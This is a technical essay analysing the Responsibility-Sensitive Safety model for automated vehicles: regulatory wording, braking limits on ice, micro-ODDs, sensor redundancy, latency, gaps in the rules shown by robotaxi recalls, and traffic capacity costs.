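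More therefore depends on the phrase "competent and careful human driver", with less mathematics to define it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers in the United States, raised concerns about the phrase in February and asked for requirements that can be assessed and verified. At the end of May, the British government proposed explanatory text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under this text, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept and account for national differences, and could use a reference driver or an approach based on the car's behaviour. A related draft on GlobalAutoRegs does not presume that any single approach is better. The guidance was still under revision in September.

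Britain's domestic law uses almost the same standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

As with braking limits, someone has to decide which behaviour is rare enough to ignore, even though IEEE's definition makes reasonableness sound like something to measure. Measurements are still necessary, for example to show that the average pedestrian walks faster than 5 km/h. But suppose researchers found that one hidden pedestrian in a thousand runs out at 4 m/s. Whether every car should then creep past every parked van would depend on how much delay people will accept to prevent those injuries. The definition also accepts a "credible" rate as an alternative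 to a measurable one, so expert opinion can be used in place of data.

Unlike a statistical standard, the legal standard does not accept behaviour just because it is common. If most drivers follow too closely, a court can still call them careless. However, a court judges one crash after it happens, while a monitor's numerical limits must be set beforehand. The two reference drivers in UN Regulation 157 are both meant to represent legally careful driving, yet one typically braked half a second after real people and the other well before them. Lawyers could not have used the words "careful and competent" to settle which was right.

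The remaining choice is a political one about who bears the risk. Assuming that hidden pedestrians move slowly saves time for people in cars but puts people on foot in more danger. The exception for standing passengers is the same kind of choice. This is another reason for regulators to choose the values, since they answer to both groups, while a manufacturer answers mainly to its customers.

The new UN rules leave much of this decision to the manufacturer. There is a decent argument for doing so, since the near-crash test revealed serious faults in regulators' numbers, and a company can correct its figures faster than an international forum can. The danger is that each company will define the careful driver to suit its own car. Requiring companies to publish their assumptions would reduce that danger, as would counting how often other road users exceed them, which a fleet of cars with cameras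 could do easily. The 2022 EU regulation does part of this by requiring manufacturers that depart from its listed parameters to document their own assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service.

The EU regulation also gives an indicative overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. That is a tenth of the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from, but a hundred times their target. Mattas and colleagues cite a lower human rate of one fatal crash per 3.4 million hours, which would make the limit about a third of the human rate. Comparing the death rate of a company's vehicles with such a limit can show that the company's assumptions, taken together, were too optimistic, though a monitor can't use the limit to decide how fast to pass a van.

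### When someone exceeds the worst case

The car is not at fault under RSS when a pedestrian exceeds the assumed limit, but regulators ask for more. Under the 2022 EU regulation, a vehicle that can no longer avoid a pedestrian may switch from trying to avoid the crash to trying to make it less severe, but only if the manufacturer can show that switching makes people safer. The regulation also forbids the vehicle to weigh lives by personal characteristics or to put its passengers' lives above those of people outside.

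For pedestrians and cyclists who emerge from behind an obstacle, the regulation's specific test requires only that the vehicle slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact. It is realistic not to require avoidance, because a person can emerge too close for any brakes to prevent a collision, but the reduction in speed is the wrong measure. A car that approaches at 50 km/h and hits a child at 30 km/h passes the test. The Waymo car in Santa Monica might have failed it because it slowed by only about 18 km/h, although its impact speed was below 10 km/h. The regulation separately requires anticipatory driving around hidden pedestrians, but sets no numerical limit. A limit on impact speed would give manufacturers a reason to make the car slow down before anyone appears.

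## Allowing for ice, worn brakes and sensor error

Even if regulators settled every limit on what other people may do, the following-distance formula would still need facts about the road and the car. It treats a_min,brake, the braking that the rear car can guarantee, as fixed, but this falls when the road ices over or the brakes wear. It also assumes that the gap and both speeds are known, although the car has only its sensors' estimates. Koopman and colleagues' paper, which also corrects the formula for crashes midway through braking, is mostly about the changes in braking and proposes a way to keep the proof despite them.

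### What decides how hard a car can brake

The friction force on a tyre can be at most μ times the force pressing it onto the road. The coefficient μ depends on the tyre and the surface, and it can differ between a car's four tyres. On a straight, level road, a car can brake at up to about μ*g*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². Slopes and bends reduce this limit.

On a descent at angle θ, the tyres press less firmly on the road and gravity pulls the car forwards, so the hardest possible braking is *g*(μ cos θ − sin θ). If μ is 0.1, as it might be on ice, a 6% descent leaves only 0.04*g*. On a 10% descent with the same friction, the brakes cannot slow the car at all. In a bend, the tyres use some of their friction to turn the car. A bend with a radius of 200 metres requires 0.32*g* of sideways acceleration at 25 m/s (90 km/h), which cuts the available braking from 0.4*g* to about 0.24*g* on a surface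 with μ of 0.4.

Koopman and colleagues also list many differences between cars and drivers that affect braking. The rear car's brakes may be hot, wet from a puddle or worn, and its tyres may be cold or bald. The front car may have better brakes or tyres than the factory fitted, or a driver who can press the pedal unusually hard. Since μ can exceed 1 for some materials, a proof that caps the front car's braking at 1*g* holds only with restrictions on the tyres people may buy.

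*Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) reports that a badly worn tyre gets about 80% of the friction of a new one, and that lowering tyre pressure from 2.5 to 2 bar raises friction by about 8%. If worn tyres reduced a car's guaranteed braking from 0.6*g* to 0.48*g*, it would need 15 metres more following distance at 25 m/s behind a car that can brake at 1*g*.

Braking depends on the strip of road under each tyre during the stop, which can differ from the average conditions a weather service reports. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes hard in tracks cleared of snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. At 25 m/s, the rear car then needs a gap of about 700 metres, compared with 90 metres if both cars are on ice and can brake at exactly 0.05*g*.

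### The table for two cars at 25 m/s

Koopman and colleagues calculate the distance for 42 combinations of braking ability, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 0.3*g*. Each figure covers the worst pair of values in its cell, meaning the weakest braking for the rear car and the hardest for the leader. A selection shows the range, in metres:

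| Leader's braking | Rear car 0.05–0.1*g* | Rear car 0.1–0.3*g* | Rear car 0.3–0.4*g* | Rear car 0.6–1.0*g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3*g* | 621.0 | 263.8 | 25.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.5–0.6*g* | 674.1 | 316.9 | 78.8 | 19.3 |
| 0.7–1.0*g* | 695.3 | 338.2 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| Above 1*g* | 727.2 | 370.0 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

The bottom row has no upper limit, and its figures are for a leader that stops instantly. When both cars have good brakes and a good road, 40.5 metres is enough. When the rear car is on ice and the leader is on a good surface, the required distance is 695.3 metres, which is too long for drivers to accept on a summer day.

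Even that isn't the worst case. Koopman and colleagues imagine an icy valley where the lead car slides down one side and up the other, then slides backwards into the car that was following at a generous distance. No following distance covers everything that can happen on a road, so a designer who sets a single distance for all conditions will make the car impractical to use without making it completely safe.

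### Dividing the conditions into small regions

One alternative would be to treat friction and braking as probability distributions and feed them through the formula. Koopman and colleagues reject this because the result would no longer be a proof. They also reject "worst" values that are only probably the worst, which they say simply buries the problem. Their remedy divides the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is meant to work, into small regions called micro-ODDs:

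1. Engineers give each region strict bounds on the quantities that affect braking. A region can also specify which obstacles, manoeuvres and equipment faults to expect.
2. For each region, they prove a following distance that holds for every value within its bounds. They can test the worst case of that region on a track.
3. They add defensive regions for conditions outside the ODD, in which the car would usually stop.
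4. During the drive, a selector estimates the conditions and chooses a region, and the monitor enforces the distance for that region.

A separate region is worth defining only if it allows a much shorter distance in a common situation and the car can detect when the region applies. Rare conditions can share one large, cautious region. A company could therefore start with a car that drives below 20 km/h in most places and add faster regions as its engineers validate them.

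The selector can use expected conditions as well as measured ones. Suppose a car is following another at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a dry road, 40.5 metres behind. The temperature is near freezing and the map shows a bridge ahead. The car has detected no ice, but bridges freeze before the rest of the road, so the selector switches to a region in which the car might brake at only 0.05*g*. To keep its speed there, the car would need a gap of 695 metres. If both cars travel at the same speed, the same formula permits only about 17 km/h at the present gap, so the car has to begin slowing well before the bridge, while its tyres still grip.

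Now suppose the selector misses the change and keeps the dry-road region. Packed snow limits the rear car's braking to 0.3*g*, while the leader, in a cleared track, brakes at 1*g*. The rear car now needs a gap of 100 metres but has only 40.5, and in the worst case it hits the stationary leader at about 67 km/h. The proof for the dry-road region is still correct, but it doesn't apply to these conditions.

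### Does this remove the problem or move it?

Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are "just shuffling uncertainty around". They agree that uncertainty remains, but argue that its new form better suits real driving because it is confined to whether the selector has chosen correctly.

That is a real improvement, because engineers can check the proof once for each region and focus their testing on whether the selector chooses the right region. But the selector then has to be extremely reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a car needs its full following distance once in 1,000 hours, that every wrong choice of region at such a moment is fatal, and that the target is one fatal accident per billion hours. To meet that target, the selector can be too permissive at no more than one in a million of those moments. Its errors will also tend to coincide with emergency stops,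 since cars make more of them on slippery roads. The paper leaves the mathematics of choosing between regions to future work, so it offers no proof that the selector is reliable enough.

The car may also be unable to observe what the selector needs. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, explains that a car can generally observe the friction limit only when its tyres reach it. Estimates made in gentle driving are noisy and sometimes wrong. Koopman and colleagues suggest testing the brakes occasionally. This helps because a car that brakes at 0.3*g* without slipping has shown that at least that much braking is available at that spot, and a_min,brake requires only a lower bound. However, staying in the dry-road region would take a test at 0.6*g*, which would be uncomfortable for passengers. The test also gives no upper bound on how hard the car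 ahead can brake.

Ojala proposes estimating friction after the drive and sharing the results. The method finds when a tyre was slipping heavily, divides the horizontal force on it by its load to get μ, and fits a smooth curve through these points along the route. In simulation, it outperformed common methods that run during the drive. Such a map could warn the next car before it reaches the ice, but only if an earlier car slipped there and the ice has not changed since. The friction values also depend on the earlier car's tyres. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* addresses this by having roadside units store a range of values for a new tyre of a typical type, which each car can adjust for its own tyre wear and pressure.

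The direction of an error matters too. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) makes the leader's braking limit depend on an estimate of the friction under its tyres. Underestimating that friction is dangerous because the leader can then stop sooner than the formula allows for, whereas for the rear car the danger lies in overestimating it. A designer therefore can't make a single friction estimate safe by rounding it down, and needs a high value for the leader and a low one for the rear car.

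### What RSS assumes about sensing

The proofs in RSS assume the description of the scene is accurate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately and list four kinds of error. The system can miss an object, report a "ghost" that isn't there, measure a position or speed wrongly, or misread a meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. An error is safety-critical if it makes a dangerous situation look safe or a safe one look dangerous. Ghosts can be dangerous because braking hard for one at high speed can cause a rear-end crash.

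For ordinary measurement errors, the RSS paper requires only that the car usually choose an action almost as good as the one it would choose with perfect information. Engineers therefore can't judge a sensor's accuracy by the size of its errors alone. Suppose a car at 30 m/s has a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, and its sensors place that vehicle 5 metres from its true position. The error is under 3.5% of the distance, but it may put the vehicle on the hard shoulder when it is actually in the car's lane and the car needs to start braking at 3 m/s². This is a further reason to measure sideways position relative to the lane, as RSS does.

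They formulate this standard for comfort. For safety, they argue that measurement errors will rarely be critical because a car that drives comfortably stays well away from the minimum distances. That argument is weak for a safety envelope, because a learned policy that habitually drives at the limit leaves no spare distance.

### How redundancy cuts the test data

Misses (dangerous situations judged safe) and ghosts (safe situations judged dangerous) are harder to allow for with a safety margin, and the target is one safety-critical error per billion hours. Verifying that rate directly would take more than a billion hours of test driving, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems, based on different technologies, that each decide whether the situation is dangerous. The car follows the majority, so the combined system is wrong only when at least two subsystems are wrong at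 the same time.

Let *p* be the chance that one subsystem misses a danger in an hour, and suppose the chance of a ghost is no greater. If errors were independent, two given subsystems would both miss with probability *p*². The paper relaxes this and allows up to *c* times *p*². There are three possible pairs and two kinds of error, so the chance of a safety-critical mistake is at most

6*cp*²

If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *c* is 1, the result is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target. Engineers can test each subsystem separately on recorded data, and each test needs on the order of 100,000 hours.

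With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the bound meets the target only if *c* is below about 1.7, which leaves little room for dependence between subsystem failures. If the failure of one subsystem made another 100 times more likely to fail, the bound would be 60 times too high. Collecting 100,000 hours of data cannot show that *c* is small enough, because each subsystem would fail only about once in that time and there would be too few joint failures to count. The assumption has to rest on an argument about how the sensors work.

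The paper argues that radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there because of reflections. The paper adds that a system affected by fog will make the car drive slowly, so a needless emergency stop would be less dangerous. This argument is plausible for errors caused by the physics of the sensors. It applies less to the software that interprets their output, since two networks can both fail on an object that was absent from their training data.

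*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested that possibility on small image-recognition tasks. The networks varied in training data, architecture and initial weights, but the errors of even the most diverse ones had a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving networks different two-dimensional views of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, worked better, but their errors were still far from independent.

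A correlation measured among frequent errors on handwritten digits may not apply to rare errors in traffic, but even a small correlation is worrying. If two subsystems each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *r*, both fail with probability of about *p*² + *rp*. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, a correlation of just 0.001 makes joint failure about 100 times more likely than it would be if the failures were independent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore calls for either an analysis of independence before anyone claims the saving or a statistical model that allows for dependent errors.

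In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Jack Weast of Intel describes two channels, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar, each of which must be able to drive the car alone. If all the sensors fed one model of the scene, the channels would not be independent, because mud on the camera could corrupt the whole model. Weast counts only failures that would prevent a proper response, so overlooking an object 50 metres off the road does not count. If each channel goes 10,000 hours between failures that count, two independent channels would go 100 million hours between failing together.

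Weast says that proving even 10 million hours directly would take 30 billion miles at 30 mph. It would actually take 300 million, so direct testing is less hopeless than Weast's figure implies. Weast also treats ghosts as a matter of comfort rather than safety, provided that other drivers keep a safe distance, but the insurers' drone videos showed that many drivers on German motorways follow too closely.

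### Putting sensor error into the distance

If a designer can bound the measurement errors, the monitor can use the worst values within those bounds. In the dry-road example, suppose the gap might be 2 metres shorter than measured and the leader 1 m/s slower. The required distance then rises from 40.5 metres to 45, a small increase compared with the effect of ice.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a general version called perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS. The sensors report a set of possible scenes, and the car may take an action only if RSS would allow it in every one. If the set contains the true scene with 99% confidence, the action is safe with at least 99% probability. A larger set gives more confidence but permits fewer actions.

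*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) simplifies the check by ranking states by risk, which in lane keeping could be the distance from the centre of the lane. The method finds the riskiest state consistent with the sensor reading and the invariant, and chooses the control action for that state. The invariant then provably holds, as long as perception errors stay within their stated limits. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates a similar step for formal models. Its workflow adds a specified uncertainty to a controller that ignores it, then modifies the controller until it is safe again.

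These methods all depend on a correct description of the possible errors. A margin around a vehicle's measured position doesn't help if the sensors miss the vehicle entirely. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor that checks the positions and speeds that go into RSS, but says that a monitor simpler than the main perception system can catch only some of that system's errors. It leaves missed objects, and detections of objects that aren't there, to a separate check with redundant sensors, which again raises the question of whether the check fails independently of the main system.

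### Allowing for delay

By the time a car acts on a measurement, the scene has changed. Safety shields traditionally assume that there is no delay between measurement and action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) constructs shields for systems that receive their input late, and calculates the longest delay under which each state remains safe. RSS already accounts for delay with its response time ρ, but ρ has to cover the response time of the whole system, which may vary during a drive.

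In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) study a car that can send its trajectory planning to a server over a 5G network. This saves on-board computing power but slows the response. They placed a dummy object in front of a simulated car 500 times and measured how long the car took to react. In 99% of runs, it reacted within 0.319 seconds when planning on board and within 0.450 seconds when using the server. Switching back to on-board planning takes another 0.054 seconds if the car has prepared for it, and 0.096 if not.

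They use these times to add a state called "guarded" between safe and dangerous. With the braking and acceleration values of the dry-road example, at 25 m/s, the thresholds would be:

- Above 38.6 metres, the car is safe even with the server's delay and may continue to use it.
- Between 35.5 and 38.6 metres, the situation is guarded. The car would be too close if it relied on the server, but it still has time to switch back and brake. It keeps using the server and starts its own planner at a low rate, ready to take over.
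- Below 35.5 metres, it switches to its own planner and carries out the proper response.

The rule for starting to use the server requires only 33.4 metres, which is enough for the on-board response time. A car 34 metres behind could therefore hand its planning to the server and have to take it back at the next check. Requiring the longer distance from the start would prevent this.

In simulation, the method used the server for less time than two earlier systems, but left the car in dangerous situations for less of that time. The second result is almost guaranteed, since both the method and the test use RSS's definition of "dangerous". The eight road drives are more informative. Seven times, a guarded situation became safe again without a switch, and six times the car had prepared before the situation became dangerous. Four times, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous, with no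 chance to prepare. The team had added 0.3 seconds to the response times to provoke such situations. Without that addition, the real car's response times were 0.49 seconds on board and 0.57 seconds with the server, noticeably longer than in simulation.

The thresholds also use response times that the system exceeds in 1% of cases. Dehler and colleagues consider this sufficient because the next planning cycle begins a tenth of a second later and will very probably be on time. Adding that tenth of a second to ρ would cover a single late cycle and increase the safe distance in the example by about 4 metres. However, a network fault can delay many cycles in a row. To handle that, the car depends on a separate check that returns planning to the on-board computer when the connection fails.

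## Finding situations that the rules do not cover

A monitor with perfect sensors and correct friction values still enforces only the rules that its designers wrote. Hasuo points out that researchers prove RSS rules one driving scenario at a time and do not yet have a comprehensive list. In scenarios the list does not cover, the monitor leaves the main controller to "do its best". Hasuo thinks a partial list is still worth having because it protects the car wherever it applies, and because a rule stays proved, so the list can only grow. This holds for each rule separately, but as the list grows, two correct rules are more likely to require incompatible actions.

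An engineer can look for gaps by taking a real or simulated crash and asking which rule applied beforehand. If none did, the rules are incomplete. Otherwise, the engineer checks whether obeying the rule would have prevented the harm. In RSS, the rules to check cover following distance, sideways distance, junctions and other people's mistakes.

### Right of way where routes cross

The combined rule is designed for roads where all lanes are parallel, which causes problems at a T-junction. Relative to the main road, a car approaching on the side road is moving sideways at full speed, so its sideways distance counts as unsafe. Every driver on the main road would have to slow down for it, even if that car had a stop sign. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore assign each car its own route and give one route priority. Before the cars reach the area where their routes overlap, the one closer to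 it counts as in front.

The lengthwise distance between the cars is safe if any one of three conditions holds. The proper response depends on which condition held just before the danger began.

| What made the distance safe | Who must respond when it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| The car without priority could stop before entering the other route | The car without priority must brake |
| The car behind could stop in time, even if the one in front braked hard | The car behind must brake, even if it has priority |
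| The cars could not reach any shared point at the same time | Both must brake |

A traffic light changes which route has priority. If a car cannot predict which way another will turn, it must respond properly for every route the other might take.

The second row allows a car to join a busy road by relying on others to brake. With the values in Intel's library, a car at 50 km/h needs about 53 metres to stop, including the response time. Suppose a driver ignores a stop sign and pulls out slowly 60 metres ahead of such a car. Under RSS, this is not yet dangerous, and if the approaching car then fails to brake, RSS holds that car alone responsible.

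Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* concedes that people would often also blame the driver who pulled out, but argues that RSS never clears a self-driving car that human judgement would blame. This holds when the self-driving car is on the main road, but if it is the one pulling out, RSS would clear it of a crash for which most people would hold it partly responsible.

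### Two routes and two contradictory duties

Where two routes diverge, checking neighbouring cars one at a time can give a car contradictory duties. In the RSS paper's example, a blue car must drive straight along one route because of a yellow car and stay in the centre of the other route because of a red car.

Priority determines which car gives way, but a second change removes the contradiction. Each car now measures its duties along its own route, and every duty becomes a requirement to brake, either lengthwise or sideways. In the example, the blue car's duty towards the red car is now ordinary braking, and its duty towards the yellow car is to stop moving sideways, so it can meet both at once.

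There is little evidence for this neat solution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that it is "easy to verify" that their inductive proof still holds, but do not write the proof out. The machine-checked proofs of following distance do not cover junctions. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* includes proofs for junctions, but they support the general approach rather than this particular set of definitions.

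### The duty to evade

When another driver breaks the basic rules, the fifth rule requires the car to take evasive action if it can do so legally. The car plans this by assuming that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking at the current rate, which the RSS paper calls a naive prediction.

A legal manoeuvre must respect the car's basic duties to everyone else and stay within the assumed limits on acceleration. The sideways limit, a_lat,accel, is 0.2 m/s² in Intel's library. At that rate, moving one metre to the side takes more than three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 44 metres. The same car may brake at up to a_max,brake, or 8 m/s², which would stop it in 12 metres. With these values, the rule rarely produces a useful swerve. In practice, it mostly makes the car brake harder than the 4 m/s² that the basic rule requires.

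### The regulator's list of crashes

The 37 crash types in Shashua's challenge to critics come from a list that NHTSA published in 2007. The list describes what vehicles were doing just before they crashed, and its scenarios account for 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles in a 2004 database. To compare RSS with human judgement, Mobileye sorts the scenarios it discusses into five groups:

- one vehicle following another
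- cutting in or drifting between lanes
- meeting oncoming traffic
- failing to give way at a junction
- hitting a pedestrian or cyclist

For each group, it works out when the situation became dangerous and who failed to respond properly.

The 99.4% figure applies to NHTSA's list, and RSS covers less. Mobileye leaves out crashes caused by vehicle failure or loss of control, and crashes where a car hits a stationary object, because RSS deals only with interactions between road users. It also leaves roads without lanes for a later article.

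The exercise shows that RSS can assign responsibility in the common types of crash between road users, and that its verdicts mostly look sensible. It cannot show that the list is complete for self-driving cars, because the list comes from crashes by human drivers, and a robotaxi may fail in ways that people rarely do. The RSS paper argues against approving a car because it passes a list of scenarios, since developers may tune the car to those scenarios with no guarantee that it will handle similar ones. RSS partly avoids this problem, because a proved rule covers every version of a situation that meets the rule's assumptions, whereas a test covers only one. But someone still has to check that real versions of each crash type meet those assumptions.

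### Searching for crashes in which nobody broke a rule

A computer can search for cases that nobody has listed. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A learning program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and earned a higher reward for causing a collision in a more likely way. The team then ran 1,000 sequences and used RSS to grade the car's behaviour at each step.

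In most of the collisions the plain search found, the car was not at fault under RSS. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. The car had met its sideways duty because it was not moving sideways. In another, the car braked hard and still hit the pedestrian with its front corner, although its behavior was proper under RSS at every step.

Corso and colleagues wanted to find the car's mistakes, so they changed the reward to favour collisions in which the car had behaved improperly. An engineer looking for gaps in the rules should do the opposite and keep the collisions in which the car did nothing wrong. Some of these will be unavoidable, and the rest may show where a new rule is needed.

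They used only RSS's following and sideways rules, so their results do not prove that RSS has a gap here. The full model also gives pedestrians routes and priority. On a residential street, a car must be able to stop before it enters the distance a pedestrian needs to stop. That distance is 50 centimetres for someone standing still. For someone running at 10 km/h, the RSS paper puts it at roughly 15 metres, but the paper's own values (half a second to react, then braking at 2 m/s²) give about 5. Mobileye's later document repeats the 15-metre figure.

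### Where the rules look incomplete

*Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (Elli and Weast, 2021) reviews research on RSS. Its abstract highlights extensions to the model, parameter choices and perception errors. Gaps in the rules have had less attention, although several are visible in the original definitions.

Of the gaps in the rules, Mobileye has done the most to fill the one for roads without lanes, such as car parks. RSS uses two-dimensional paths there, and the 2017 paper limits how fast a car can change direction and assumes that an emergency stop follows a circular arc. The distance between cars is safe if their possible stopping paths never come too close. RSS therefore does cover driving outside marked lanes, despite criticism that it has nothing to offer there, but these definitions have had far less scrutiny than the following-distance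 rule.

A harder problem is that the rules can conflict when two other drivers make mistakes at once. Suppose a car is merging into yours from the side while another approaches too fast from behind, and neither driver responds properly. Braking would let the first car in, and accelerating would get you away from the second. Each can be a legal evasive manoeuvre, and the fifth rule then requires both. The argument that RSS duties never contradict each other covers only the basic duties, not evasive manoeuvres. In defence of RSS, the conflict arises only when two drivers are at fault at the same time, and no model can guarantee an escape from every such situation. A designer could add a rule for choosing between the manoeuvres, but it would have to consider all the cars together, which RSS avoids to keep computation fast and safety provable.

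The naive prediction is also weakest when it is needed, because a driver who has just made a mistake may well notice and correct it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software after a crash of this kind in Las Vegas. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025), a robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that another car would keep moving forward. The other car stopped, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction", which could occur above 40 mph when a car crept out of a driveway.

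Zoox did not say that it used the naive prediction, but that method would have produced the same error until the other car began to brake. A good defence of RSS is that its right-of-way rule comes first and does not depend on predicting what the other driver will do. Under that rule, the robotaxi had to brake if the other car entered the road while the robotaxi could still stop. With Intel's values, stopping from 40 mph takes about 77 metres. The prediction would matter only if the other car entered when the robotaxi was closer than that.

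RSS also has no rule for harm that involves no other road user. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. An engineer could extend RSS by treating the edge of the water as a stationary car, but the monitor would then have to distinguish a flood from a puddle. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Narrowing the ODD is a legitimate way to make a set of rules complete, because a car needs no rule for conditions it never meets, but it works only for hazards that somebody has already identified.

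Finally, a car can obey RSS without ever making progress. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds a sixth rule to the usual five, that a car changing lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap. It bases this rule on the original paper's aim of avoiding overly defensive driving. The rule permits the car to move but does not require it to, so a stationary car still complies. Making progress should be the learned policy's job, and a monitor that forced cars into gaps would be dangerous. But stopping can be dangerous too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes Zoox cars that crossed the lane line near junctions and sometimes stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Under RSS, a car in that position must stay where it is if an oncoming car is too close.

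### Three robotaxi incidents

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move.

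The RSS following-distance rule would probably have prevented both collisions. It uses the pickup's present position and speed and allows for the hardest braking, so it does not need to predict the pickup's path. RSS also covers vehicles of any shape by taking the worst case over every point on them, which would include the part sticking out. It would have failed only if the sensors had also mismeasured the pickup's position or speed. An envelope is best at catching errors like this, where an ordinary rule covers an unusual situation.

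The second incident happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalling 950 Driverless Cars After Pedestrian Dragged in Crash* (2023) reports that the robotaxi could not stop in time, hit her and then dragged her. Cruise's recall addressed the car's behaviour after the impact. According to NHTSA, the car might try to pull over when it should stay still, including after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

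No RSS rule would reliably have prevented the first contact, because a person thrown across a lane moves faster than any speed the rules could reasonably assume for a pedestrian. The RSS proofs only cover events up to a collision, so they guarantee nothing about the dragging that followed. But under the proper response, a stopped car must not set off towards someone who is too close. A monitor that applied this rule after a crash would have kept the car still, provided that the car had stopped and was still tracking the pedestrian.

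That second condition is hard to meet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a similar weakness in Zoox's cars, which in rare cases could start moving from a stop after losing track of a person lying beside them. A useful extra rule would have the monitor treat a person last seen close to the car as still there until the sensors confirm that the space is empty. RSS already requires cars to allow for people hidden behind obstacles, and this rule would extend that to people hidden by the car itself.

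In the third case, two rules conflicted. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, but they must also stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while children might still have been crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), nobody was hit, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took priority over getting out of its way.

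RSS would not have prevented this, because it includes no duty to wait for a school bus and the cars did not collide with anyone. Its rule on limited visibility might have made the cars pass slowly. The case also shows why it helps that basic RSS duties all reduce to braking. A car cannot obey both "stay where you are" and "get out of the way", so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority. A separate monitor with the single rule that a car must not move while the bus is signalling would have overruled the mistaken reasoning, as long as it recognised the signals.

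On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, records that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Changing the order of the two rules could not have prevented this, because the car acted on wrong information about the bus. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

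## Measuring and reducing overcaution

Every rule that engineers add to cover a missed hazard creates more situations in which the monitor brakes. This is easy to see on a busy motorway. With the values in Intel's library, a car at 130 km/h keeps 152 metres from the one in front, and other drivers will treat much of that as free space. If one of them moves into the middle of it at the same speed, that driver is at fault under RSS, but the car behind still has to restore a safe distance. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it will slow to about 104 km/h before the distance is safe again. The traffic behind has to slow down too, and another driver may then move into the reopened gap.

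When the car itself is trying to change lanes, there may be no gap that satisfies the rules. At 50 km/h, the same values require about 41 metres in front and 77 behind, because the library allows 2 seconds for other drivers to react. Including the car's own length, the gap must be almost nine seconds of travel at that speed, which is rare in heavy traffic.

Long gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. *Communication and Computing Resource Optimization for Connected Autonomous Driving* (2020) treats throughput as inversely proportional to the safe distance, which is nearly right when gaps are much longer than cars. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane at 130 km/h carries up to 1,860 cars an hour under the half-speedometer rule and up to 830 with the library's values. Capacity under the library's values peaks at about 1,090 cars an hour at 41 km/h and falls at higher speeds, because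 braking distance grows with the square of speed.

### What each measure hides

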